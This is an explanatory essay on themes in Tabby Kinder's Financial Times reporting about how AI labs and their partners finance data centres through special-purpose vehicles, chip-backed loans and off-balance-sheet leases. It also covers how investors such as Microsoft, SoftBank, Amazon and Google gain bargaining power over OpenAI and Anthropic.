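# Recurring themes in Tabby Kinder's reporting on AI companies and their governance

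## Tabby Kinder's AI reporting and the financial terms it uses

Tabby Kinder is a Financial Times journalist who writes about where technology companies get their money. Much of her recent work concerns artificial intelligence. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable AI models, need data centres full of specialised chips, and these cost far more than a young company earns. In 2025, OpenAI signed deals to buy $1.4 trillion of computing power over eight years and expected annualised revenue of $20 billion that year, according to *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025), a Financial Times story republished by The Irish Times.

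Banks, investment funds, cloud companies and shareholders have put up the difference up front, and they want something in return, such as a share of the ownership, a say over the lab's legal form or a claim on a building. Those terms affect who can tell an AI lab what to do, so stories written for the finance pages also bear on how society governs AI.

### From accounting to AI

Kinder covered hedge funds and auditors before she reported on AI. She wrote about hedge funds for Financial News, a Dow Jones publication, and also worked as a senior reporter and news editor at The Lawyer. At The Times of London she was professional services correspondent, covering Britain's largest accountants, law firms and auditors, along with insolvency and restructuring (Graham, 2019, *FT hires Kinder for tax, accounting beat*). The State Street Institutional Press Awards named her best newcomer to financial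 journalism in 2017. She joined the Financial Times in July 2019 as tax and accounting correspondent. The paper made her its Asia financial correspondent in September 2020 (Roush, 2020, *FT names Kinder its Asia financial correspondent*).

The Financial Times later created the post of West Coast financial editor for her. According to InPublishing's *Financial Times announces three appointments in the US*, she was to lead coverage of San Francisco as a financial centre, including the growth of venture capital firms (funds that buy stakes in young companies) into major financial players. The announcement singled out crypto as the busy area of Silicon Valley and did not mention AI.

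AI then became a good part of Kinder's beat. In 2023 she was writing about venture capital and defence start-ups. In November 2024 she wrote about loans to new companies that rent out AI chips, and by mid-2025 she was covering OpenAI's relations with Microsoft, its largest backer. *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks* (Criddle, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) describes the negotiations over OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional company. In December 2025 she turned to the financing of a Michigan data centre in the Financial Times' *Oracle’s $10bn Michigan data centre in limbo* (2025), which the trade site Construction Owners credits to her and Rafe Rosner-Uddin.

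Two other Financial Times stories from the same weeks cover closely related subjects. The circulating copies and summaries have no byline, so this section includes them in the sequence as the newspaper's work.

| Date | Subject | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June 2025 | Microsoft's talks with OpenAI | Cristina Criddle, Tabby Kinder, Rafe Uddin, George Hammond |
| 28 November 2025 | Borrowing by OpenAI's partners | Financial Times |
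| 17 December 2025 | Blue Owl, Oracle and the Michigan data centre | Tabby Kinder, Rafe Rosner-Uddin |
| By 24 December 2025 | Data-centre spending moved off balance sheets | Financial Times |

### What a byline establishes

The June 2025 story's byline lists four reporters, Criddle in Amsterdam and the other three in San Francisco. An outsider cannot tell from it who spoke to Microsoft's people, who spoke to OpenAI's, or who wrote the text, so the byline does not support attributing the findings to Kinder alone.

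Both of the 2025 stories that carry her name are joint work. *FT taps Hammond as West Coast deputy bureau chief* (Roush, 2026) reports that Hammond covers venture capital and artificial intelligence for the paper. The partners make sense given that background and the need for sources on both sides of a story about two companies bargaining with each other. Two joint bylines are too few to establish that she writes debt stories alone and boardroom stories with others, and the December debt story, also joint, counts against that pattern.

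Other outlets often omit the reporters' names when they republish or summarize a Financial Times story. The Irish Times printed the November story with a Financial Times copyright line and no byline. Reuters' *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025) credits the newspaper for the June story but names none of its four journalists. A missing name in a republished copy therefore doesn't show who did or didn't write the original.

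Reposted copies also show only one version of an article that editors may have changed during the day. One copy of the Michigan story includes the fall in Oracle's share price "following the FT's report", which must have been added after the story was first published.

The credit "FT analysis" marks a figure that the newspaper's own staff worked out, rather than one that a company disclosed or a source passed on. Such a figure depends heavily on what they choose to count, as the November story shows. Its headline figure of almost $100 billion has three parts. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion to invest in OpenAI or help build its data centres, and the newspaper labelled only this part as its analysis. Blue Owl, Crusoe and similar firms relied on deals with OpenAI to service about $28 billion of loans. Banks were still discussing a further $38 billion, according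 to people familiar with the matter.

The parts add up to $96 billion, but more than a third of that was a loan under negotiation. The Financial Times allowed for this by writing that the partners were "on course to amass" the debt. In Fortune, Edwards (2025) wrote without this qualification, in *OpenAI’s partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*, that the companies "have taken on" the whole sum.

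Something similar happened to the December figure. The technology site Fudzilla, citing a Financial Times analysis, reported that financial institutions had supplied at least $120 billion "in debt and equity" for tech groups' computing infrastructure. Catenaa's headline, *Tech Companies Moved Over $120Bn Data Centre Debt Off Books* (2025), describes the whole sum as debt. To work out how much money lenders could lose, readers need the original wording and the meanings of "debt" and "equity".

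### Equity, debt and who bears the loss

An invented company, Alder, has cash and property worth $200 million and owes $50 million. Its balance sheet lists what it owns and owes on a given date. What it owes to lenders is debt, which it must repay with interest however the business performs. The remaining $150 million is equity, which belongs to the owners. They get no fixed repayment, only what is left after the company pays its lenders, which could be nothing or a large sum. "Equity" can also mean an ownership stake, as when Microsoft and OpenAI argued over how much equity Microsoft should receive.

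Alder now wants a data centre that costs $100 million. It could pay $20 million from its own cash and borrow $80 million. It would then have $280 million of property and cash, and $130 million of debt. Its equity would still be $150 million, but its debt would have more than doubled, and the next lender would probably charge it more.

Alder could instead lease the same building from a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that exists to borrow for and own one project. An investment firm, Birch, sets up the SPV and acts as its sponsor, meaning it organises the project and puts in the equity, here $20 million. The SPV borrows the remaining $80 million, builds the data centre and leases it to Alder for 15 years at $12 million a year. If the loan carries 7 per cent interest and the SPV repays it in equal yearly instalments, it pays about $8.8 million a year. That leaves Birch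 roughly $3.2 million a year before running costs, or 16 per cent on its $20 million, and Birch still owns the building through the SPV when the lease ends.

The $80 million loan is now the SPV's debt, and Alder's own borrowing is still $50 million. This is called keeping debt off the balance sheet. Alder still has an obligation, because it has promised $180 million in rent. Accounting rules generally require a tenant to show a long lease as a liability once it can use the building. Before then, the promise appears only in the notes to the accounts, which fewer people read.

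Suppose Alder stops paying rent when the SPV still owes $60 million and the building would sell for only $40 million. With a non-recourse loan, the lender can claim the project's assets but not the sponsor's other property, so it takes the building and is left $20 million short. Birch loses its stake and owes nothing more. The SPV may still have a claim on Alder for unpaid rent, but that claim is worth little if Alder has run out of money. The lender therefore depends mostly on the tenant's ability to pay rent, and a careful lender will study Alder more closely than Birch.

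If the $80 million comes from an investment fund rather than a bank or buyers of publicly traded bonds, the loan is private credit. The term describes who lends, so private credit can be recourse or non-recourse, and it can go to an SPV or directly to an ordinary company.

OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, follows this pattern on a much larger scale. Blue Owl, an investment group, and Crusoe, a data-centre developer, set up a joint SPV. Blue Owl put in about $3 billion of equity, the bank JPMorgan lent about $10 billion, and the software and cloud company Oracle leases the site to supply OpenAI. JPMorgan has no recourse to Blue Owl or Crusoe and would take the land and the data centre if Oracle failed to pay. Because JPMorgan is a bank, its loan is not private credit, even though an investment group arranged the deal. The length of Oracle's lease is unclear, as the Financial Times gave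 it as 17 years in November and 15 years in December.

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, describes vehicles like Abilene's as a common structure. According to the paper, the technology company often holds a minority stake in the vehicle and also signs the long lease, so it can be both tenant and part-owner.

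A senior OpenAI executive, whom the newspaper did not name, described the strategy as a question: "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?" "Leverage" here means to use someone else's capacity to borrow, which is why the strategy appeals to an AI lab.

Some labels for companies recur in the reporting. A hyperscaler is one of the few companies that run very large cloud computing networks, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A neocloud is a newer company, such as CoreWeave or Crusoe, that rents out AI chips or builds data centres for AI. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's business became a PBC in October 2025.

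### Report, argument and inference

News stories about private negotiations mix statements with different levels of support, and readers can easily mistake them all for the newspaper's own findings. The June 2025 story is good practice for telling them apart.

Criddle and her colleagues reported that Microsoft had considered halting its talks with OpenAI if the two could not agree on matters such as the size of Microsoft's stake, and relying instead on its existing contract, which ran until 2030. They attributed this to people with knowledge of Microsoft's plans, who also stressed the company's "good faith" and said that the two sides were meeting daily. Fortune (2025) reported that, under an agreement reached in October 2025, Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. This does not show the earlier report to be wrong, because that report described what Microsoft was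 ready to do in June and did not predict the outcome.

The story also reports that one person close to OpenAI argued that Microsoft needed the lab's intellectual property to keep up with Google and Meta. One person close to Microsoft called the existing contract acceptable and said the company was happy to run it to its end. Each side would be expected to want its argument in print halfway through a negotiation. The reporters vouch that people in those positions made these arguments, but not that the arguments are right.

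Named sources also argue their own case. In December, Kinder and Rosner-Uddin reported that Blue Owl would not back the Michigan project after negotiations stalled. Oracle replied that its development partner had picked the best investor from a competitive group, "which in this instance was not Blue Owl". Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025) carried that reply the same day. In both accounts Blue Owl is outside the deal, but they differ over who turned down whom. Oracle's shares were already well below their September peak, which gave the company good reason to prefer its own version.

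Readers have to draw their own inferences about governance. Criddle and her colleagues reported that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to change its corporate form, and that it risked losing billions from other investors if it missed a year-end deadline. A reader may conclude that an investor held something close to a veto over how an AI lab governs itself. That seems a fair reading of the facts, but the reporters did not draw that conclusion themselves. The story offers even less basis for judging whether such a veto makes a lab safer or more reckless, which depends mostly on what the investor wants.

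## Borrowing for data centres and dependence on a few firms

In November 2024 Kinder reported that some of Wall Street's largest institutions, including Blackstone, Pimco, Carlyle and BlackRock, had lent more than $11 billion to neoclouds. The stock-research site TipRanks credits the story to her. Moomoo's full copy, *Wall Street Frenzy Creates $11bn Debt Market for AI Groups*, has no byline and lists CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda Labs among the borrowers. CoreWeave had raised more than $10 billion of debt in 12 months.

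### Loans against chips

The neoclouds owned Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. CoreWeave borrowed against its GPUs and spent the loans on thousands more. If a neocloud defaulted, the lender would take the chips and the contracts with the customers who rent them.

The contracts probably mattered more. When CoreWeave announced its first $2.3 billion loan in August 2023, its annual revenue was $25 million, according to two people close to the company, so the loan was about 92 times its yearly sales. Some of its largest lenders took part because Microsoft had signed a multiyear contract worth more than $1 billion. "They won the contract then said we need $2bn of GPUs," said a person close to the deal.

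Chip prices start to matter when a contract ends or a customer stops paying, because the lender then has to sell the chips or find someone else to rent them. During 2024, the market price of an hour on a GPU fell from $8 to about $2. A chip that runs all year would earn about $70,000 at the old price and $17,500 at the new one. According to Kinder's story, many contracts would expire within a few years, which would probably put a glut of chips on the market. Nate Koppikar of the hedge fund Orso Partners told the newspaper that "chips are a depreciating, not appreciating, asset." He is a short seller, meaning he profits when prices fall, but the only serious dispute is over how fast chips lose value.

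Demand for old chips has since held up fairly well. Matt Britzman of the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown said in City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* that cloud companies still find renters for six-year-old Nvidia A100s. In 2026 six finance groups backed a $500 billion Nvidia plan under which lenders would treat GPUs much like a toll road or a power plant, according to The Next Web's *Six finance giants back Nvidia’s $500bn plan to fund the AI buildout*. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has an interest in lenders accepting that comparison.

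The year a chip was bought may matter more than its age. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that a newcomer buying at 2026 prices, which a memory shortage has raised, faces a full cost 3.2 times the running cost of an older, paid-off fleet. In his scenarios, those who bought in 2026 do worst if AI labs can hold their prices for top models, but the losses fall on chips bought in 2028 and 2029 if cheap open models push those prices down. In either case, the loans Kinder described in 2024 are not the most exposed.

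Lenders seem to look at the customer when they set rates. The venture capital firm Wing reports in *How the GPU Became Collateral* that CoreWeave pays 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate when a hyperscaler is the customer, and 4.5 to 5.5 points above it when the customer is weaker. The hardware is broadly the same, so the rates should be much closer together if lenders were relying mainly on the chips.

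### The $120 billion in separate vehicles

The Financial Times' unsigned December 2025 analysis covers a larger sum that technology companies raised through special purpose vehicles. Fudzilla's *Big Tech hiding AI debt* (2025) describes each deal.

| Company | Amount | Make-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | $66 billion | Debt only: $10 billion for Abilene, $38 billion for sites in Texas and Wisconsin, $18 billion for New Mexico |
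| Meta | $30 billion | About $27 billion of debt and $3 billion of equity |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab | $20 billion | At most $12.5 billion of debt |
| CoreWeave | $2.6 billion | Debt to fund its OpenAI contracts |

These amounts add up to $118.6 billion, but the analysis put the total at more than $120 billion. The $3 billion of equity in the Abilene data centre most likely explains the gap, since the amounts for Meta and xAI include equity while Oracle's covers only debt. Adding it gives $121.6 billion, which fits the newspaper's wording of "debt and equity". Debt alone comes to at most $108.1 billion, so treating the whole sum as borrowing overstates the borrowing by about a tenth.

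Bloomberg's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) had already covered Meta's and xAI's vehicles in October. The Financial Times added the total and found that Oracle accounts for more than half of it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had disclosed no significant financing of this kind.

### What Meta paid at Hyperion

Meta's deal is for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana. Blue Owl owns 80 per cent of the SPV, Beignet Investor, and Meta owns 20 per cent. Meta will operate and lease the site. Pimco bought about $18 billion of the bonds, according to The Information, a technology news site.

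The bonds paid 6.58 per cent interest. That was close to the rate on "junk" debt, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, although S&P had rated the bonds A+. In *Study*, an investor who blogs as findvalue23 compared the bonds' rate with the 5.44 per cent cost of Meta's own long-dated bonds and rounded the difference to one percentage point. On $27 billion, that is $270 million a year, or about $6.5 billion over 24 years.

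City AM also gives $6.5 billion as Meta's cost for keeping the debt off its balance sheet, but the figure is rough. Using the unrounded gap of 1.14 percentage points would raise it to $7.4 billion. Both figures assume that the SPV repays none of the principal for 24 years, and gradual repayment would lower the cost. The price of the bonds then rose by about 10 per cent, which suggests that investors would have accepted a lower rate.

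The deal left Meta room to borrow more. A few weeks later it raised another $30 billion in the ordinary bond market, where the Hyperion debt did not count against it. The lease terms helped, because Meta committed to four years at a time instead of 20, according to TipRanks, citing The Information. A tenant generally records only the rent it is committed to, so a four-year lease produces a much smaller liability than a 20-year one.

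Meta can leave the data centre after four years, but the loan lasts more than 20, so Meta also gave the investors a "residual value guarantee". If it leaves and the data centre is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to make up the difference, up to a cap. Meta therefore kept a good part of the risk it was paying to have off its books. The Star's *Meta seeks data centre financing for AI deal* (2025) described lenders competing heavily for the loan once Meta had offered the guarantee.

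City AM calls the accounting "legal and disclosed". Fortune (2026) reported in February that the rating agency Moody's had counted $662 billion of data-centre leases that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had signed but not yet begun. These leases are not yet current liabilities, and the companies will record them as they start. Moody's said the building boom strains traditional accounting measures.

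That is a good answer to the charge that companies are dodging the rules on unfinished buildings, but a weaker one to the worry about Hyperion. When the site opens, Meta will probably record a few years of rent, while the $27 billion stays on Beignet's books and the guarantee remains a promise on which Meta may never have to pay. Investors will still have to read the notes to Meta's accounts to find out how much it could owe.

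### Abilene, payment by payment

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has no guarantor as rich as Meta. Blue Owl and Crusoe's SPV owes JPMorgan about $10 billion for the site, and Oracle is the tenant, according to the unsigned November 2025 story in The Irish Times. Kinder's November 2024 story mentioned a $3.4 billion deal between Crusoe and Blue Owl for a Texas data centre to serve Oracle and OpenAI, which appears to be an earlier stage of the same project.

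OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, Oracle pays rent to the SPV, the SPV pays JPMorgan, and Blue Owl and Crusoe keep what is left. The interest rate is not public, but at 7 per cent, repaying the loan in equal instalments over Oracle's 17-year lease would require about $1 billion a year, so the rent would have to be at least that.

If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle would still owe the rent, because its lease is with the SPV and does not depend on OpenAI. JPMorgan, Blue Owl and Crusoe would still get their money. OpenAI itself owes JPMorgan nothing. Oracle's shareholders would take the loss, which would be smaller if Oracle could find another customer for the computing power.

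Oracle could absorb $1 billion a year, but if OpenAI ran out of money, the shortfall would hardly be limited to one site. The New Mexico site, which Oracle also leases, and the Texas and Wisconsin sites are for OpenAI too. On the same assumed terms, the $66 billion of debt on all these buildings requires nearly $7 billion of rent a year. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, OpenAI has reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, an average of about $60 billion a year. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would lose that income while still owing the rent, plus interest on the $18 billion of bonds it had already sold to pay for its OpenAI commitments. Analysts at KeyBanc expected Oracle to need to borrow $100 billion over four years to deliver the contracts.

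If Oracle stopped paying rent, the SPV could not pay JPMorgan, whose non-recourse loan gives it a claim on the site alone. Blue Owl's roughly $3 billion of equity would absorb the first losses. Since the project raised about $13 billion, the site's value would have to fall around 23 per cent below its cost before JPMorgan lost anything in the early years, and further once the SPV had repaid some of the loan.

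How bad this gets depends on why Oracle stopped. If Oracle had troubles of its own and OpenAI was still healthy, JPMorgan would own a building that OpenAI still wanted to use. If OpenAI's collapse had brought Oracle down, JPMorgan would be selling a huge AI data centre just as the largest buyer of computing power had left the market, and the lenders in New Mexico and Wisconsin would be selling too. JPMorgan's main protection is Oracle's credit, but S&P has since cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one notch above junk, citing its AI spending and reliance on few customers, according to the trade publication Capacity.

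### Suppliers, investors and a shared customer

"Concentration" can mean that only a few companies supply computing power, that one company both invests in an AI lab and sells to it, or that many lenders depend on one customer. Each carries different risks, and the evidence that Kinder herself documented them is stronger for some than for others.

Her November 2024 story is strongest on the scarce supply of chips. Neoclouds needed Nvidia's chips to grow, and CoreWeave's prospects depended on getting the next generation as early as it had got the last. Nvidia denied favouring anyone. "We don't help anybody jump the queue," said Mohamed Siddeek, who headed its venture capital unit. One banker on the debt deals found Nvidia's position reassuring because "Nvidia won't let things get too bad". That may be true of a single struggling neocloud, but it is less comforting if demand for AI falls, since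 Nvidia's own sales would fall too.

The same story covers investors that are also suppliers only in the case of neoclouds, reporting that Nvidia held stakes in some that were among its largest customers. The evidence on AI labs comes from later reporting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025) recounts that in autumn 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to filling data centres with Nvidia chips, and that critics promptly called the deal circular. Microsoft, already a large shareholder in OpenAI, also sold it $250 billion of cloud services.

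To see the objection, suppose a chipmaker invests $10 in a lab, which spends it on chips. The chipmaker reports $10 of sales and owns part of the lab, but no outside money has come in. Its stake gains value if the lab does well, but if the lab fails, the chipmaker has in effect given the chips away. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats such loops as ambiguous, since some are signs of a healthy, self-sustaining industry and others serve to inflate market values.

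In OpenAI's deal with the chipmaker AMD, by contrast, the customer gets a stake in the supplier. OpenAI (2025) announced that it will install AMD chips drawing 6 gigawatts of power. AMD will let OpenAI buy up to 10 per cent of AMD's shares for one cent each, according to the technology site The Decoder. AMD gains no hold over OpenAI, and the share offer works more like a very large discount.

Kinder's credited work has one early case of lenders depending on the same customer, in which they relied on CoreWeave's contract with Microsoft, which could easily pay. The much riskier case, where the customer is OpenAI, comes mainly from the unsigned November and December 2025 stories. JPMorgan, a group of mostly Japanese banks, CoreWeave's creditors and Oracle's bondholders decided separately to lend, but all need OpenAI to keep paying its bills.

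Those bills are very large, but the totals are less certain than they look. The Financial Times put OpenAI's deals at about $1 trillion in October 2025. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Computing Deals Top $1 Trillion* (2025), that figure was based on more than 20 gigawatts of capacity at roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, as estimated by OpenAI's executives. It was therefore an estimate of equipment costs, not a sum of signed invoices. The newspaper's November total of $1.4 trillion averages $175 billion a year over eight years, nearly nine times the revenue OpenAI then expected.

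### The later figures

Off-balance-sheet commitments have kept growing. By July 2026, Moody's put them at $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for data centres still under construction (Fortune, 2026). Moody's described the commitments as equivalent to debt but saw no imminent threat to the hyperscalers' investment-grade ratings. Yamada (2026), in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, reported a higher figure from a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that also counted long-term contracts for chips and servers not yet delivered. The same five companies had $1.35 trillion of debt on their balance sheets.

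The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* compared this to the accounting that brought down Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The comparison goes too far because Enron misled investors about its vehicles, while these companies disclose their commitments in the notes to their accounts. Britzman also makes a fair point about size when he notes that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expected close to $700 billion of operating cash flow in 2026. But his list leaves out Oracle, the largest user of SPVs in the Financial Times' total.

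The BIS economists support the newspaper's main concern. They call these arrangements "shadow borrowing" and describe how trouble could spread if an SPV were unable to replace a loan that falls due, private credit funds all pulled back at once, or investors called on a guarantee like Meta's. Banks are exposed too, because they provide credit lines to the vehicles. But the economists also found that ordinary bonds, not SPVs, were the hyperscalers' main source of outside finance, with more than $100 billion issued in 2025. The cost of insuring that debt also rose, most of all for companies with weaker ratings, so investors had noticed the risk. The Information reported in *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* that by 2026 lower-rated builders had to offer lenders big concessions, even CleanSpark, which was developing a site for Meta.

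OpenAI is also no longer the only AI lab on which so much borrowing depends. Anthropic rents the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI and xAI's parent SpaceX, for about $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, according to Matsuoka. Anthropic also has a $35 billion computing vehicle of its own, and chose the London neocloud Fluidstack for its first gigawatt of capacity, as Capacity reported. Fluidstack has approval to borrow more than $10 billion from Macquarie and others against its Nvidia chips, according to Kruppa in *Chip-Backed Borrowing Boom Propels AI Computing Startups*. Kinder reported in 2024 that Macquarie had lent $500 million to Lambda Labs.

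A second big customer helps lenders if OpenAI fails because of its own mistakes and its users move to Anthropic. It helps much less if businesses want less AI than both labs have planned for, because both would struggle to pay at the same time.

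## Lab missions and the power of investors

A lender to a data centre mostly cares whether the tenant can pay. A shareholder in an AI lab has a wider interest, because the value of the shares depends on what the lab builds, what it charges and what it decides not to release. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they exist to develop advanced AI for humanity's benefit. The worry about their investors runs like this:

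1. To carry out its mission, a lab has to build frontier models, the most capable ones.
2. Building them takes far more money than the lab earns.
3. The people who supply the money want rights or returns in exchange.
4. Those rights or returns can conflict with the mission.

If all of this is true, a lab can pursue its mission only by giving influence to people who may not share it.

Kinder's stories are good evidence that labs need outside money and that investors bargain hard. They don't establish that a lab has to build frontier models to pursue its mission. A lab could instead study other companies' models or campaign for regulation, which would cost far less. Labs usually reply that they need to be at the frontier to influence the industry, and reporting on their finances can't show whether they're right.

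A demand for returns also isn't enough to create a conflict with the mission, since an investor who wants steady revenue may want a safe and reliable product too. The closest thing to a real conflict in Kinder's reporting is a contract clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that came up in Microsoft's talks with OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement

OpenAI began as a non-profit. To raise money, it created a subsidiary that capped investors' profits and reported to the non-profit's board. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, according to Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026). By June 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure that would let it raise more money and eventually list its shares.

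Criddle, Kinder, Uddin and Hammond report that Microsoft's contract already gave it 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, up to $92 billion, and the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models. The revenue share would come to $4 billion a year on the $20 billion of annualised revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025.

OpenAI and Microsoft were arguing over how much of the restructured business Microsoft should own, with proposals ranging from 20 to 49 per cent. At OpenAI's $300 billion valuation, those stakes would be worth $60 billion and $147 billion. The companies were also renegotiating their contract. One person who had discussed the talks with Microsoft executives said the deal would move revenue away from Microsoft, and that stock market investors cared more about this revenue than about a stake in OpenAI.

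Microsoft could therefore afford to fall back on its existing contract unless OpenAI offered terms at least as good.

OpenAI had much less time because of its promises to other investors. Those in its last two funding rounds had agreed that their equity would become debt if the conversion failed. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led the latest round, could cut its $30 billion investment by $10 billion if OpenAI had not converted by the end of the year. Since OpenAI could not convert without Microsoft's approval, SoftBank's deadline strengthened Microsoft's position.

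OpenAI could also put some pressure on Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was considering accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour. People close to OpenAI were also confident that investors would stay even if the conversion ran late. If they were right, the deadline was less dangerous than its terms suggested.

Other coverage doesn't help much in judging this, because both Reuters and heise online's *Microsoft wants to sit out the contract with OpenAI until 2030* relied on the Financial Times.

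Besides Microsoft, the attorneys-general of Delaware and California had to approve the conversion, and Elon Musk was challenging it in court with support from former OpenAI employees.

### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI and Microsoft announced their agreement on 28 October 2025. They said the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, so Microsoft's slightly larger stake did not give it control.

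Microsoft got a stake near the bottom of the range the two sides had discussed, but it did better on access to technology. Previously, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, defined as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Fortune describes this power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights. Under the new agreement, an independent expert panel must verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft's extended access includes models that pass that threshold.

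Here the investor's interest and the mission do seem to conflict. If AGI matters as much as OpenAI believes, a non-profit has good reason to keep it outside one company's commercial contract, and OpenAI gave up part of that protection to complete its conversion. But OpenAI also had a financial motive to declare AGI early and escape the contract, so the panel may well make an honest decision more likely. Criddle and her colleagues reported in June that the old clause would probably be removed, but they did not connect it to any decision about the safety of a model.

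### Formal control and bargaining power

Formal control is the legal right to decide, for instance by appointing directors or using a veto in the company's charter. Bargaining power is the ability to make a decision harder or more damaging for the company. An investor may withhold consent that a contract requires, attach conditions to its money or refuse to invest again. A supplier may limit the company's computing power.

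Microsoft's right to approve the conversion fits better under bargaining power than under veto power, because it covered only one transaction and OpenAI could buy Microsoft's consent, which it eventually did. Microsoft could not have used that right to replace a director or to stop OpenAI from delaying a model.

| Event or right at OpenAI | Type of power | What the holder could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
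| Microsoft's approval of the conversion | Bargaining power | Block the conversion and keep the old contract |
| SoftBank's year-end condition | Bargaining power | Withhold $10 billion |
| Terms of the last two funding rounds | Bargaining power | Turn equity into debt |
| Microsoft's right of first refusal on computing | Bargaining power | Claim OpenAI's infrastructure business before a rival could |
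| Approval by two attorneys-general | Formal power of the state, not of investors | Refuse the conversion |
| The foundation's right to appoint directors | Formal control | Replace the board |

Two former Microsoft executives told Financial Times reporters that the company's relations with OpenAI were already badly strained because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had demanded more computing infrastructure and faster delivery.

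A board can have the legal right to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which investors had no right to elect, dismissed Altman. It agreed to take him back within days, after Microsoft offered him a job and most of the staff threatened to follow him there. The employees probably mattered at least as much as Microsoft, since an offer of jobs would have meant little if they had wanted to stay at OpenAI.

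### Investors' doubts about OpenAI in 2026

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that some of OpenAI's backers were questioning its $852 billion valuation. The Irish Times' copy of the article, *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts*, has no byline.

OpenAI was moving towards business customers and coding tools, where Anthropic was strong. One early backer asked why, when ChatGPT had a billion users and was still growing fast, and called OpenAI "a deeply unfocused company". An investor in both labs said buying into OpenAI's latest round meant assuming it would list on the stock market at $1.2 trillion or more, about 41 per cent above its current valuation. Anthropic looked cheaper at $380 billion. Its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, against OpenAI's $25 billion in February, although the two companies count revenue differently.

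Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, replied that the suggestion of weak investor support "defies the facts". OpenAI had raised $122 billion the month before from more than 25 investors, in an oversubscribed round. That shows OpenAI could find backers, but it doesn't resolve the doubters' concern that those backers had paid too much.

The oversubscribed round also suggests that individual investors had little influence over OpenAI that spring, because others were waiting to replace any who refused to invest. The complaints were about focus and price, and none of the investors quoted wanted OpenAI to be more or less careful about safety.

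Contracts gave Microsoft more power over OpenAI. Microsoft had indicated it would take legal action if OpenAI's new $50 billion partnership with Amazon breached Microsoft's exclusive cloud deal. Six months after the settlement, Microsoft could still use a contract as bargaining power to limit OpenAI's choice of partners.

OpenAI has since sought a higher private valuation, but by 4 December 2026 it had cut its target to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is only slightly above the $1.2 trillion that the investor in both labs had needed. If OpenAI issues new shares to reach that valuation, earlier investors will gain less per share than the rise in valuation suggests.

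### Anthropic's trust and stock market listing

Anthropic fits the argument less well, because it has raised enormous sums while giving its investors very few votes. Kinder's bylined stories on neoclouds, the Microsoft talks and the Michigan data centre are about other companies, so Anthropic's own filing is the better source on its investors' voting power.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, as shown in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public, as Lichtenberg noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

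| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
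| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, which elects the other three. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Together they hold 28 per cent, slightly more than Microsoft received in OpenAI, but have no vote on general matters.

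In November 2026 Anthropic sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It raised another $26 billion by selling non-voting shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

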